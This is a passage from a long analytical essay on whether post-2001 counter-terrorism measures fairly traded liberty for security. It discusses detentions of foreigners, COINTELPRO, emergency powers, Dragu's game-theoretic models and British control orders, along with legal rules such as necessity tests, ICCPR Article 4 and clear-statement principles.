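The moral and constitutional argument is that the rights at stake belong to everyone, not only to citizens. The US Constitution reserves the vote for citizens but guarantees due process and equal protection of the laws to any "person". In January 2002 John Walker Lindh, an American whom US forces had captured with the Taliban in Afghanistan, came home to face charges in an ordinary criminal court, where some of the best lawyers in the country defended him. At the same time the military was holding 158 foreign prisoners at Guantánamo Bay without charges, lawyers or any review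 by a judge. The attorney general said Lindh could not be tried by the president's new military tribunals because he was a citizen, although the Supreme Court had long allowed such tribunals to try citizens who fought for an enemy.

Defenders of the double standard answer that all nineteen hijackers were foreigners, and that a country may presume its own citizens to be loyal. This gives investigators some reason to look harder at foreigners, but it does not justify giving a foreigner a worse hearing after his arrest, because a court needs a fair procedure to find out whether the suspicion was right.

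Cole argues that treating Arab and Muslim communities as suspects harms security, partly because it makes them less likely to help the government. They are much better placed than the FBI to notice a terrorist in their midst. The argument is plausible, though he doesn't measure how much help the government lost. The flood of tips in September 2001 gives it some indirect support, because the FBI had plenty of reports from people who found their neighbours strange but needed reports from people who knew those neighbours well enough to tell whether anything was wrong.

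Cole also argues that suspicion based on a group makes investigators careless. In the 1980s the FBI spent three years watching a group of Palestinian activists in Los Angeles, whom Cole later represented. Agents who attended one of their fund-raising dinners did not understand Arabic, and judged from the posters, the music and the "general mood" that the money was for militants. The bureau found no evidence of a crime, but still urged the immigration service to deport them. Hany Kiareldeen, a Palestinian, spent nineteen months in jail on secret evidence. When he learned part of the accusation, he showed that he had not lived in the apartment where he had supposedly met the plotters of the 1993 World Trade Center bombing. All seven immigration judges who saw the full record rejected the government's claim that he was a threat. Cole, a lawyer, chose these examples himself and had no reason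 to pick cases that the government got right. Still, they show how a weak procedure can keep investigators from discovering a mistake.

The remaining argument appeals to citizens' self-interest, since measures aimed at foreigners have later been extended to citizens. In 1919, after a bomb attack on the attorney general's home, the government rounded up 6,000 suspected immigrants in 33 cities because of their politics, and deported 556. J. Edgar Hoover, who coordinated the raids, later used similar methods against thousands of citizens in the anti-communist campaigns of the 1940s and 1950s. During the Second World War, the government extended its presumption against enemy aliens to Americans of Japanese descent. President Bush's order on military tribunals covered only foreigners, but within months his administration claimed the power to hold two citizens, Yaser Hamdi and José Padilla, indefinitely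 and without trial.

This pattern is real, but it has exceptions. In 2004 the Supreme Court ruled that Hamdi was entitled to challenge his detention, and when Congress put the military tribunals on a new footing in 2006, it again limited them to foreigners. Cole notes that citizens resist measures aimed at them. People across the political spectrum objected to a plan to recruit eleven million Americans, such as delivery workers and meter readers, to report suspicious activity, and Congress dropped it. If citizens can usually protect themselves like this, they have less reason to fear what the government does to foreigners. Cole's moral argument matters most when the majority could take other people's liberty without ever losing its own.

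### Proof that a sacrifice works

Waldron makes a related demand in his 2003 article, that anyone who wants to reduce liberty for security should show that the reduction will make people safer. He suspected that after an attack many people want their government to do something drastic, and feel better once it has, whether or not this hinders any terrorists. This demand is compatible with his later view that fear is part of insecurity, because he can accept that the relief is real and still deny that it justifies locking up an innocent person.

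Supporters of the phone records programme pointed out that a search could show that a foreign plot had no American connection, which would reassure officials and save them effort. The oversight board that studied the programme doubted that Americans should accept the routine collection of all their calling records because it helped in cases where there was no threat to the United States.

Taken strictly, Waldron's demand would rule out nearly every new measure, since nobody can prove beforehand that an untried method will work. A government that has just suffered an attack has to act on guesses. It is more reasonable to demand evidence soon after a measure begins, and more evidence when the measure takes more from each person. In the case of the detentions, officials soon realized that many of the people they had arrested might have no connection to terrorism. By 22 September 2001 the immigration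 service was urging its agents to arrest only people in whom the FBI had an interest, but nobody used the same information to release the people already in jail sooner.

The attorney general told the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General that clearing someone is akin to "proving a negative". He was right, which is why the burden of proof matters so much. If detainees stay in jail until the FBI is certain that they are harmless, some innocent people may never get out. Requiring the FBI to produce some reason for suspicion within a set time would free most of them, but it might occasionally free someone dangerous.

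### Whether emergencies make majorities more unjust

Critics of the measures taken after 2001 often explained them as a failure of democracy. People in a democracy normally protect themselves by voting and forming alliances, but this works badly for an unpopular minority. American judges have accepted a version of this idea since 1938, when a footnote in the Supreme Court case *United States v. Carolene Products* suggested closer scrutiny of laws aimed at such minorities. The critics argued that this failure is especially likely in an emergency, so judges should be especially watchful then.

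Posner and Vermeule argue that majorities are no more likely to exploit minorities in an emergency than at other times, and that judges are less able to correct such injustice during an emergency. *Democratic Failure and Emergencies*, a note by James McDonald in the Virginia Law Review, summarizes their view as being that minorities may lose in an emergency but also lose in normal times.

Cole had given reasons to think otherwise. Foreigners cannot vote even in peacetime, but he argues that war also stirs up nationalism, so the majority gives foreigners' interests even less weight. He cites polls in which about 80 per cent of Americans thought racial profiling wrong before September 2001, and nearly 60 per cent favoured ethnic profiling of Arabs and Muslims afterwards. Posner and Vermeule could reply that people changed their views because they had learned something about the danger. The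 polls also covered different practices, since the earlier debate was largely about police stopping black drivers. The change still shows that an emergency can quickly create a majority for treating a minority differently, whatever the reason.

McDonald's answer relies on the Japanese internment. Legal History Blog's *McDonald takes on Korematsu revisionism* (2008) observes that historians know this history well but current debates often neglect it. Some of the history favours Posner and Vermeule. California had restricted land ownership by Japanese immigrants since 1913, and Congress had all but ended immigration from Japan in 1924, so hostility was part of normal politics long before Pearl Harbor. Some white farmers who supported the removal were glad to be rid of competitors. But peacetime hostility had never put 70,000 citizens in camps. The war gave people who already disliked Japanese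 Americans an argument that the president, Congress and the Supreme Court were all willing to accept. McDonald remains ambivalent about applying the theory of democratic failure broadly, which seems wise, since one terrible episode cannot establish how majorities usually behave.

The dispute matters more for judges than for the distributive critique. If Posner and Vermeule are right that a majority exploits minorities equally often in war and peace, courts have no special reason to be stricter in wartime. But the man in the Brooklyn prison can still object that other people took his liberty for their own safety, and their doing so in peacetime too doesn't answer that objection.

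### Attacks that never happened

The arrests in the United States after 2001 may have prevented attacks despite the lack of terrorism charges. Some would-be attackers may have stayed away because they heard about the arrests, and some of the people the government deported may have been dangerous even though nobody could prove it.

Finding no terrorists is also weak evidence about a small group. If each of the 762 detainees had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a terrorist, there would be a 47 per cent chance that the group contained none. Officials could therefore have been right about the risk and still have found nobody, even if the FBI identified every terrorist it held. This explanation is much less convincing for special registration. Among 80,000 people, the same rate would mean about 80 terrorists, and finding none would show that the rate was far lower or that the method could not detect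 them.

Comparisons with people or places that escaped a measure are more informative than a count of charges. Hawaii had no mass internment, most of the FBI's offices operated without New York's rule, and Britain did not detain its own citizens. These comparisons are imperfect because Hawaii had martial law, New York had more leads and had just suffered the worst of the attacks, and the foreign suspects in Britain may have been more dangerous than the British ones. But in each case a government facing much the same threat managed without the harsher measure, and the people who wanted that measure did not show that it was necessary.

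The selection of cases is also a problem. They are famous largely because people objected to them, which led to the lawsuits and official inquiries that supply the evidence. A measure that burdened a few people and clearly stopped a bombing would attract less criticism, and the government might keep its success secret. Measures that burden everyone slightly also attract little attention once people are used to them. To find out how often governments restrict a minority's liberty for the majority's safety, researchers would need a complete list of the measures taken after each attack, including dull ones such as the stronger cockpit doors that airlines fitted after 2001, which did not restrict passengers' liberty.

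## How stronger state power can make people less secure

A government that detains people or reads their messages to stop an attack could use the same powers against the people it is protecting. Waldron argued in 2003 that civil liberties give people some security against their own government, so weakening them can reduce one danger and increase another. He worries that the means people give a government for fighting their enemies "will be used by the government against its enemies" (quoted in Rana, *Who Decides on Security?*, 2012). The government's enemies may include journalists, strikers and opposition leaders as well as terrorists.

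We therefore have to add the risk from the state to the risk from attackers, as with the armed police who mistook residents for bombers. Suppose a new police power saves five lives a year in a city, or 250 over fifty years. If there is a 1 in 100 chance that some government during those years will use the power to kill 25,000 people, the expected loss is also 250 lives, and the power saves nobody on balance. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, the expected loss is 2.5 lives and the power is well worth having. Nobody can measure such a chance with any confidence, which is a problem for both sides, but a minister who leaves it out of the calculation is in effect treating it as zero.

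### Locke's lions

Hobbes thought that people without a government could not live safely, because each had a right to do whatever survival required and there was not enough for everyone. Gearty explains that Hobbes's remedy was almost total submission to a sovereign, like a child's to its father.

Later in the seventeenth century, John Locke asked why people who feared their neighbours would give one of those neighbours unlimited power. It would be foolish, he wrote, to guard against polecats and foxes and then "think it safety, to be devoured by lions". An absolute ruler is more dangerous than an ordinary neighbour because he has more power and nobody can punish him. A subject who quarrels with him has no independent judge to turn to. Locke concluded that ruler and subject are still in the state of nature, which government was supposed to end.

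Locke's argument suggests asking whether a detainee can still appeal to someone the jailer does not control. It doesn't automatically rule out longer detention or wider searches, since few governments after 2001 asked for absolute power.

The political theorist Judith Shklar gave this worry its best-known modern form in her 1989 essay "The Liberalism of Fear". She argued that liberal politics should first of all prevent cruelty by people with public power, and the fear that such cruelty spreads. She wanted liberalism to confine itself to politics and to "proposals to restrain potential abusers of power" (quoted in *Judith Shklar's Ethos of Skeptical Vigilance*). According to The UnPopulist's *If Eliminating Fear of the State Is a Liberal Country's First Job*, she also recognized that people fear the state more the further they are from power. Some readers find this modest programme complacent,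 and Hall tries to answer them in *Complacent and Conservative?*.

Waldron cites Shklar's essay when he discusses torture. In the introduction to his 2010 collection, he writes that torture "metastasizes" and affects everything else a state does. A government may promise to torture only outsiders, but everyone's safety then depends on whether officials class them as outsiders. The American record after 2001 partly supports him. A Senate inquiry found in 2008 that harsh interrogation methods approved for Guantánamo had reached military prisons in Afghanistan and Iraq. There is much less evidence that they reached ordinary American police stations.

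### The FBI and its political targets

Between 1956 and 1971 the FBI ran a secret programme called COINTELPRO, short for "counterintelligence program", to disrupt political groups inside the United States. It began with the Communist Party, at a time when the Soviet Union had spies in the country. The bureau later extended it to the Ku Klux Klan, black nationalist organizations and students who opposed the Vietnam War.

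A Senate committee under Frank Church investigated the FBI's COINTELPRO programme in the mid-1970s and found that the bureau had approved more than 2,000 actions under it. Agents wrote anonymous letters to break up marriages and contacted employers to get people dismissed. They spread false rumours that some activists were police informers, which could have got them killed. In Chicago, the bureau sent an anonymous letter to the leader of a street gang, telling him that the Black Panthers, a militant black organization, had ordered his murder. It also mailed Martin Luther King a recording from its hidden microphones, with a letter that he took as an invitation to kill himself.

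The bureau justified all this as protection against subversion and violence. Some of its targets were violent, and its campaign against the Klan probably prevented some crimes. But the letter to the gang leader made a killing in Chicago more likely. The case closely fits Waldron's warning because the FBI misused its powers without a coup or a new dictator. J. Edgar Hoover ran the bureau throughout, under four presidents of both parties.

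In 1972 the Supreme Court ruled that the president could not order wiretaps on domestic groups without a warrant. Justice Lewis Powell noted that successive presidents had authorized such surveillance for more than 25 years without guidance from Congress or a definitive ruling from the Court. He accepted that the government had to protect itself, but warned that governments tend to suspect the people who most strongly dispute their policies, and that the term "domestic security" was vague enough to include those people.

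Surveillance can do harm even if the police never act on what they hear. Time's *The New Line on Wiretapping*, published during Richard Nixon's presidency, reported the ACLU's complaint that the government's policy had cast "a chill and a pall" over legitimate protesters. On Waldron's account of security, those protesters were already less secure, because they could no longer be very sure of going to a meeting without consequences.

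### Powers that outlast the emergency

A government has fewer chances to misuse an emergency power if it gives the power up after the crisis. Critics often say that governments rarely do this, so each crisis leaves the state stronger than the last one did. Scholars call this the ratchet theory, after the tool that turns in only one direction.

There is a good deal of evidence that emergency powers persist. According to Rana, Congress had renewed the Patriot Act ten times in a row by 2011 without meaningfully narrowing it. He also counts some 200 American "standby statutes", which give the president extra powers in certain emergencies. About thirty take effect when Congress declares war, and more than 170 others apply in wartime or when war is imminent. In March 2025 President Trump invoked one of the oldest, the Alien Enemies Act of 1798, to deport Venezuelans whom his administration accused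 of belonging to a gang, although Congress had not declared war. Britain's Prevention of Terrorism Act of 1974 was supposed to be temporary, but Parliament kept renewing or replacing it until it passed a permanent law in 2000.

Posner and Vermeule doubt the ratchet theory, which holds that government powers rise in every crisis and never fall. They argue that its supporters have not identified a mechanism for this and that history contains too many counterexamples. Lincoln's suspension of habeas corpus ended, and so did the internment of Japanese Americans. Congress repealed the Sedition Act of 1918, which punished wartime criticism of the government, two years after the armistice. Americans had stronger protection for speech in 2001 than a century earlier, though they should have had very few liberties left if every war had permanently reduced them. Some powers that outlast a crisis, such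 as stricter airport security, may be ones the country should have had all along.

Robert Jackson, a Supreme Court justice who had been the chief American prosecutor at Nuremberg, made a similar observation in *Wartime Security and Liberty Under Law*, a 1951 lecture. He said the United States had come through two modern wars without serious or permanent damage to its system of liberty, but he thought this might be due "more to good fortune than to wisdom". Enemies had not invaded the continental United States or bombed its cities, and the government had faced no large, well-organized opposition at home. If he was right, the two wars are little evidence of how the country's institutions would perform in a worse one.

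Jackson also knew that the legal principle behind a security measure can outlast the measure itself. When the Supreme Court upheld the removal of Japanese Americans in 1944, he dissented and compared the principle behind the ruling to "a loaded weapon" that any later government could pick up. The internment camps closed, but the Court did not clearly repudiate the ruling until 2018.

Posner and Vermeule are right that emergency powers do not always become permanent. Even section 215 of the Patriot Act, the basis for the bulk collection of phone records, lapsed in 2020. But the argument that stronger state power can make people less secure requires only that some powers survive and are used for purposes nobody discussed at the start. The Espionage Act of 1917, which Congress passed to catch spies and people who obstructed the war effort in the First World War, is still in force, and prosecutors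 used it in 2013 to charge Edward Snowden with leaking documents to journalists. A power that ends with the emergency can also do a lot of harm while it lasts.

### Secrecy

Voters and judges can restrain a government only if they know what it is doing. In *Secrets and Leaks* (2013), the political theorist Rahul Sagar describes how the secrecy officials need to protect informants and surveillance methods also lets them conceal abuses. Judges or members of Congress can inspect the secrets on the public's behalf, but they depend on the executive for much of their information and must work in secret themselves, so the public can't tell whether they are doing it well. Sagar thinks this leaves leaks as one of the most effective checks, though an uncomfortable one, because leakers are unelected and may have bad motives.

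The public learned of the FBI's COINTELPRO programme because burglars broke into a bureau office in Media, Pennsylvania, in March 1971 and sent the files to newspapers. The bureau ended the programme the next month, and the congressional investigation came years later. Congress likewise decided to end the bulk collection of phone records after Snowden's leak.

After September 2001, the US government closed some deportation hearings to the press. Judge Damon Keith ruled against the closures in 2002, writing that when a government decides which facts people may see, "selective information is misinformation." A government can also publish its successes and classify its mistakes, which leaves anyone weighing liberty against security with a biased sample of the evidence.

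### Who judges the threat

The officials who estimate the size of a danger also receive the powers that a high estimate would justify. This can distort policy even when they are honest. People who look for plots all day will probably think plots are more common than other people do, and they may fear blame for an attack as much as the British ministers did.

Rana argues that Americans used to distrust this arrangement. Hobbes favoured an all-powerful sovereign but did not believe that rulers understood danger better than their subjects. He thought that how people see good and evil, like how they see colour, depends on their own senses and temperaments. In his view, somebody has to settle the resulting disagreements, but a popular assembly can do so as legitimately as a king. Locke also considered people equal judges of danger, but for the opposite reason, since he believed that everyone could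 use reason to recognize a threat.

American courts once applied something like Locke's view even in war. In *Mitchell v. Harmony* (1851), a trader sued an army officer who had seized his goods during the Mexican–American War, partly to keep them from the enemy. A jury found that no immediate danger had justified the seizure, and the Supreme Court upheld the verdict.

Rana dates the change to the 1930s and 1940s. Pendleton Herring, a political scientist who helped write the National Security Act of 1947, argued that modern threats were too complicated for ordinary citizens and needed professional management. Justice Felix Frankfurter brought similar assumptions to the Supreme Court. Once people accept these assumptions, a legislator or judge who questions a security programme seems to be overstepping their role. Rana thinks this explains why sixty years of reforms did so little to restrain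 presidents. Congress would gain a new role in security policy and then use it to approve what the executive was already doing.

His history understates how much the dangers have changed. Locke was thinking mainly of quarrels over property, which neighbours could see for themselves. They can't see an intercepted message in a foreign language or judge whether a group has the skill to make a nerve agent. Experts know more about the size of such dangers, but that does not settle how much liberty people should give up to reduce them, or whose. Experts can also explain their reasoning. In the wiretapping case, Powell answered the claim that judges could not understand internal security by saying that if a threat was too subtle for senior officials to explain to a court, there might not be good grounds for the wiretap.

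### How weaker privacy can make an attack more likely

Even a perfectly informed agency may ask for powers that make the public less safe. The political scientist Tiberiu Dragu proved this for a simple case in *Is There a Trade-off between Security and Liberty?* (2011). His model is a game between a terrorist organization and an agency that tries to stop it.

The law sets the level of privacy, *p*. The terrorists choose their level of activity, *a*, and the agency chooses its level of effort to prevent an attack, *e*, each without seeing the other's decision. The probability of a successful attack, *P*(*a*, *e*), rises with the terrorists' activity and falls with the agency's effort. The agency's costs, *C*(*e*, *p*), rise at an increasing rate with its effort, as do the terrorists' costs, *K*(*a*, *p*), with their activity. If *D* is the harm that an attack does to the agency and *T* is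 its value to the terrorists, the agency chooses *e* to minimize *P*(*a*, *e*)*D* + *C*(*e*, *p*), and the terrorists choose *a* to maximize *P*(*a*, *e*)*T* − *K*(*a*, *p*). Dragu assumes that privacy lowers the terrorists' costs and raises the agency's, so he grants supporters of surveillance their main premise.

If the law reduces privacy, terrorism becomes harder and the terrorists do less. This gives the agency less reason to make an effort, but its work also becomes easier, which encourages it to do more. If the first effect is stronger, the agency's effort falls, possibly so far that an attack becomes more likely even though the terrorists are less active.

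An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the terrorists mount a plot with probability *a* and the agency stops it with probability *e*, so the chance of a successful attack is *a*(1 − *e*). A successful attack raises the terrorists' payoff by 100 and lowers the agency's by 100. Under strong privacy, plotting lowers the terrorists' payoff by 12.5*a*², and trying to stop plots lowers the agency's by 50*e*². Under weak privacy, these amounts become 31.25*a*² and 48*e*². When each side makes its best choice given the other's choice, the results are as follows.

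| | Strong privacy | Weak privacy |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that terrorists mount a plot | 80% | 60% |
| Chance that the agency stops it | 80% | 62.5% |
| Chance of a successful attack | 16% | 22.5% |
| Agency's expected loss from attacks | 16 | 22.5 |
| Agency's cost of effort | 32 | 18.75 |
| Agency's total loss | 48 | 41.25 |

In Dragu's model, reducing privacy can make people more likely to suffer an attack and still benefit the security agency, because the agency gains more from the effort it saves than it loses from attacks. Dragu proved that the agency in this model always prefers less privacy, whether or not the public becomes safer, because its opponent does less and its own work takes less effort. A legislature that relies on the agency's expert advice about privacy laws would therefore get the same advice in either case.

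The result depends on the numbers. If weaker privacy cut the agency's costs to 35*e*² instead of 48*e*², the chance of an attack would fall to about 15 per cent, slightly below where it started. One could also object that the agency's savings benefit taxpayers, who might prefer to spend the money on hospitals. If an attack costs the public only 100, the public also gains, leaving aside the value of its privacy. If an attack costs it 400, its total loss rises from 96 to 108.75. The model shows that a loss of privacy can reduce security, but only evidence about real agencies could show how often it does.

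*The Moral Hazard of Terrorism Prevention* (Dragu 2017) extended the model to governments that restrict speech after an attack. France did this in January 2015, after gunmen killed staff of the magazine Charlie Hebdo. Within three weeks prosecutors had opened 150 cases against people accused of defending or glorifying terrorism. In the extended model, an agency that expects new restrictions after an attack has slightly less to lose from the attack, because its work will be easier afterwards, so it may try less hard to prevent it. Few officials seem likely to think this way about a massacre, but an agency might well delay an expensive reform if it expected new powers to make the reform unnecessary.

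A third model concerns the communities that terrorists come from, whose members can warn the police or discourage recruits. Dragu and Polborn (2014), in *The Rule of Law in the Fight against Terrorism*, assumed, as Cole had, that repression makes these communities less willing to help. Much of the repression is secret, so the community reacts to the repression it expects. Even a government that understands this cannot win more help by quietly showing restraint, so each extra measure looks worthwhile. When voters demand more security, the government represses more, the community expects it to, and the loss of help can outweigh the gain. A publicly known legal limit lets the community count on some restraint.

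Dragu and Polborn support the assumption about cooperation with research on Muslim communities in the United States and Britain, which found that willingness to help the police depended mainly on whether people thought counter-terrorism policy was legitimate. They also list studies from Israel, Spain, India and elsewhere in which repression made terrorism worse, though these studies don't show how often repression works.

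### When the state is too weak

Hobbes would reply that the people who fear the state have forgotten what life is like without one. Where a government cannot enforce its laws, militias and criminal gangs rule instead, without legal limits such as warrants. Locke's comparison of private enemies to small animals understates the danger from a warlord with a thousand armed men. The invented city's calculation should therefore include the risk of giving a government too little power as well as the risk of giving it too much.

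Shklar could accept most of this, since only a state strong enough to enforce the law can prevent private cruelty. A government with plenty of police officers, good laboratories and secure borders can also still need a judge's permission to search a house. Hobbes denied that a government could stay both strong and limited in this way, because he thought that whoever could check the sovereign would be the real sovereign. Several centuries of constitutional government count against him, although most constitutions leave the executive some discretion in an emergency. Locke allowed for this too, letting the executive act without legal authority when sudden danger left the legislature no time, a power he called prerogative.

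In his Brookings paper, Wittes offers an alternative to both the image of scales and the fear of the state. He describes liberty and security as living in "hostile symbiosis", a term from evolutionary biology. Each needs the other to survive, but too much of either can threaten the other. He argues that surveillance can therefore create liberty as well as destroy it. His example is the surveillance of what he calls platforms, such as the internet, which people use for trade, conversation and creative work. If criminals make a platform too dangerous to use, people lose the freedom it gave them, and a government that polices it may restore that freedom.

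Symbiosis is a better description than a pair of scales, and it corrects the assumption that every new power must reduce freedom, but it is less helpful for judging a particular proposal. A government that monitors a network for fraud can also learn who is organizing a protest there, so the same programme may strengthen both sides of the symbiosis. Whether people end up freer will depend on the programme's legal limits and on whether anyone outside the agency can check that it keeps to them.

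### Whether liberalism has always put security first

Mark Neocleous, a left-wing critic of security politics, argues in *Security, Liberty and the Myth of Balance* (2007) that the balance between liberty and security is a myth, which hides that liberalism's central concept has always been security. If he is right, liberals who appeal to their tradition against a new detention law will find that the tradition supports the law. He regards the authoritarian concessions that some liberals made after 2001 as the natural result. He wants people to criticize the concept of security itself rather than seek a kinder or more radical version of it.

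Locke's prerogative is some evidence for this, though Rana thinks that Neocleous makes too much of it in a later book. Locke expected emergencies to be rare, and he left the public to judge whether the executive had acted in its interest, with revolution as the last resort. That safeguard is weak for a single prisoner, who is unlikely to be able to start a revolution, but it is very different from letting the executive define the danger and judge its own response.

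Shklar's liberalism is harder for Neocleous to dismiss, because the security it puts first is protection from the state. But his challenge still reveals a risk in defending liberty as a kind of security. Jacobin's *Yours, Mine, but Not Ours* (2012) calls security the most effective and lasting justification that governments have had for suppressing rights. Someone who defends the warrant requirement only because it protects people from the police has accepted a debate over whether the police or the threats they fight are the greater danger. The government will usually win that debate just after a bombing, while the evidence of police abuse is still secret.

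## Rules proposed in place of balancing

Critics of balancing liberty against security have mostly proposed that governments instead follow rules when deciding what to do after a bombing. These rules limit whom the government may burden and specify what it must show before it acts.

### Equal burdens

Under the equal-burden rule, officials may impose on a few people only what they would be prepared to impose on everyone. The rule addresses the complaint that a majority gains safety by restricting other people's liberty. Its classic statement comes from the U.S. Supreme Court case *Railway Express Agency, Inc. et al. v. New York* (1949). To reduce distractions in traffic, New York City had banned advertising on vehicles, but it let firms advertise their own business on their own delivery trucks. A city court fined the Railway Express Agency, which sold advertising space on about 1,900 trucks.

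The Supreme Court upheld the fine. Justice Robert Jackson agreed but wrote separately about equality. He argued that striking down a law for violating liberty may leave every government unable to deal with the problem, while striking it down as unequal still lets the government act if it applies the law more widely. Jackson thought requiring laws to apply widely was the best practical protection against arbitrary government, because officials who can "pick and choose only a few" escape voters' anger.

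Cole's Boston Review essay offers some supporting evidence from the months after September 2001. A proposal for a national identity card, which would have affected everyone, made no progress, while the detention of foreigners met little resistance. Even the judges who ruled against the secrecy of those detentions did so mainly to protect the rights of citizens and the press.

The rule can't require identical treatment, because putting one suspect under curfew would then mean putting the whole country under curfew, which nobody wants. Jackson therefore allowed a law to treat people differently if the difference between them relates to the law's purpose. He accepted that advertising for hire and advertising one's own goods distracted drivers equally, but he still voted to uphold New York's ban because he saw a real difference between the two. A minister with a list of suspects could find a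 relevant difference between them and everyone else at least as easily.

### Control orders

A government can also achieve equality by restricting more people. After the Law Lords ruled against the Belmarsh detentions, Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism Act 2005, which let the home secretary put suspects of any nationality under a "control order". *Control Orders in 2011* (Anderson 2012) describes the whole system. David Anderson, a barrister, was Britain's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation and could read the secret files.

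By the end, most orders included a curfew of up to 16 hours a day, an electronic tag, a boundary the suspect could not cross, and limits on whom he could meet or telephone. The home secretary made 23 of the 52 men under these orders move to another town. Some orders lasted more than four and a half years. To impose an order, the home secretary needed only reasonable grounds to suspect a man of involvement in terrorism, and had to consider the order necessary to protect the public. A court reviewed each order, but the man could not see all the evidence. A lawyer with security clearance, called a special advocate, represented his interests in the secret part of the hearing. One man's wife said, "You literally feel as though you are fighting a ghost."

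At first, all the men under control orders were foreigners whom the government had detained without trial. By the end of 2011, nine men were under orders, all of them British. In total, the orders covered 28 foreigners and 24 British citizens. Anderson called it ironic that a power usable only against foreigners had given way to one that ministers ended up using only against citizens.

The change met part of the distributive critique. Ministers could no longer detain foreign suspects indefinitely, and the suspects they had detained went from prison to curfew. But 24 British citizens lost liberties that ministers could not have taken from them under the old law. Foreigners could also still be treated more harshly than citizens, because bail conditions for those awaiting deportation could be stricter than any control order. In one case, a court confined a man to his home for 22 hours a day.

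The political protection Jackson hoped for was also weak. Any resident could in theory receive a control order, but only 52 men did, fewer than one in a million residents, and the government suspected all of them of involvement in Islamist terrorism. Most voters had no more reason to fear a control order than to fear detention in Belmarsh.

Whether the 52 men had grounds for complaint depends largely on whether they were terrorists. Anderson judged the orders effective at disrupting plots and reported that the home secretary suspected most of the men of being hardened terrorists. However, he had a "firm impression" that in some cases the evidence would not have shown involvement in terrorism to be more likely than not. At least five of the men had faced terrorism charges that ended in acquittal or that prosecutors dropped. So the system probably still took liberty from some innocent people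 to make others safer, through hearings in which they could not answer all the evidence. Control orders removed one unfair way of choosing suspects, but they did not settle how sure a government must be before it restricts someone.

Applying the burden more widely might have increased resentment. Anderson found no evidence that control orders were counter-productive, and thought they caused less resentment than police stop-and-search powers, which affected far more people.

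### Necessity and milder alternatives

A necessity rule forbids a restriction if a milder measure would achieve the same purpose. It is a response to Posner and Vermeule's presumption that governments are usually on the security–liberty frontier, because it makes the government show that no milder measure would work. Ignatieff includes a version in *Democracy and the Lesser Evil*, where he asks whether the authorities have tried less coercive measures without success.

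The rule works best when judges apply it to each restriction separately. Some men under control orders lived in housing chosen by the government, and one received official letters about things like greasy kitchen walls and wet clothes on radiators. The system that replaced control orders could make it a crime to break such housing rules, punishable by up to five years in prison. Anderson doubted that this would always be necessary to prevent terrorism.

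Moving suspects to another town is a harder case. Anderson had no doubt that it broke up networks, and in 2011 the High Court twice upheld it as necessary and proportionate. Later that year Parliament replaced control orders with Terrorism Prevention and Investigation Measures (TPIMs), which did not allow relocation. They also limited curfews to the night and guaranteed suspects a telephone and a computer with internet access. To compensate, the government spent much more on covert surveillance, and MI5, the domestic security service, accepted that the overall risk should not rise substantially.

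Relocation had therefore been necessary only because the government was not then paying for more surveillance officers. A court can hardly order a minister to hire more, so it will often approve a restriction that more money would have made unnecessary. But two men absconded under the new, milder measures, in 2012 and 2013, and Parliament allowed relocation again in 2015. MI5 may have been too hopeful, or the country may have accepted a little more risk than it later wanted.

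The result of a necessity test does not depend on who bears the loss. Detaining a thousand innocent people would pass if it were the only way to prevent an attack, even though the detainees would be giving up their liberty for everyone else.

### Emergencies and Article 4

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that most countries have joined, combines a necessity rule with some fixed limits. Article 4 lets a state suspend some of its human-rights duties, which is called derogation, during an officially proclaimed public emergency that threatens the life of the nation. The state may suspend rights only as far as the situation strictly requires, and only in ways consistent with its other duties under international law. It may not discriminate solely on the ground of race, colour, sex, language, religion or social origin.

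Some rights stay in force whatever the emergency:

- the right to life
- freedom from torture and from cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment
- freedom from slavery and servitude
- freedom from imprisonment for failing to fulfil a contract
- freedom from punishment under a criminal law passed after the act
- recognition as a person before the law
- freedom of thought, conscience and religion

This list supports Waldron's view that some rights, such as the right not to be tortured, should hold however great the danger.

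The protection is narrower than it looks, because the right to liberty is not on the list of rights that governments may never suspend. Britain suspended that right under both the Covenant and the European Convention to detain the men in Belmarsh. Article 4 also doesn't name nationality as a forbidden ground of discrimination, so a government that detains only foreigners can argue that it has complied. The Law Lords could rule against the Belmarsh detentions partly because the European Convention has a broader rule against discrimination. Article 4 forbids only discrimination based "solely" on the grounds it names, so a government can also say that it chose people for their religion together with some thin suspicion.

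A government can also avoid the conditions on derogation by keeping a measure just mild enough not to need one. The 2005 Act allowed full house arrest under a derogation, but no minister ever used that power. All 52 men received the lesser kind of order, which did not require Britain to declare an emergency. The courts still enforced the men's other rights, but an exceptional power had become part of ordinary law.

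### Clear laws and closer scrutiny

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposes rules to correct the political process that produces unfair burdens. In *Minimalism at War* (2004), he argues that courts should not let the executive intrude on important liberties unless Congress has clearly authorized it. He also argues that anyone who loses their liberty should get a hearing, and that judges should rule narrowly because they may lack information about the threat. He expects that Congress will usually approve a measure when there is a good argument for it, so requiring authorization should reduce security only slightly.

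This responds to the worry that officials will take power for themselves, but a legislature may be just as willing to burden a minority. Sunstein observes that voters resist restrictions that burden many people at once but may welcome unjustified ones that fall on an "identifiable few". According to the summary of Sunstein (2005), in *Fear and Liberty*, governments under threat often choose selective restrictions over broad ones. Sunstein therefore also proposes that judges look more closely at measures aimed at particular groups.

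The internment of Japanese Americans shows why Sunstein needs this addition. He reads the Supreme Court's wartime decisions as applications of his first rule, which requires clear authorization. The Court upheld the exclusion of Japanese Americans from the West Coast, which Congress had supported by making it a crime to disobey the military's orders. In December 1944 it ordered the release of Mitsuye Endo, whose loyalty the government did not dispute, because nobody had clearly authorized the detention of loyal citizens. Under this rule, clear approval was enough to force people from their homes, and Endo was released only after more than two years in detention.

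The Court applied a similar rule in 2006, in *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld*. Sunstein's *Clear Statement Principles and National Security* explains that the decision barred the president from setting up military commissions without explicit permission from Congress. The rule forced a public vote within months, but Congress again limited the commissions to foreigners. Closer scrutiny might have helped, but it depends on judges willing to question the government in an emergency, and Posner and Vermeule advise judges against doing that.

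Hearings can also be less fair than they seem. From 2009, a man under a control order had a right to know enough of the case against him to instruct his special advocate. Anderson thought that British judges had achieved "a substantial degree of fairness", but that no procedure could be wholly fair if a person could not hear and rebut the detailed evidence.

### Expiry dates and independent review

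Expiry dates are meant to deal with powers that outlast an emergency. If a law lapses automatically, its supporters have to make the case for it again, when people may be less frightened and know more about how it works. The law on control orders expired every twelve months unless Parliament renewed it, and an independent reviewer reported before each debate. Parliament renewed it every year, and Lord Carlile, the reviewer for most of that time, later called the debates "a bit of a fiction, to be frank".

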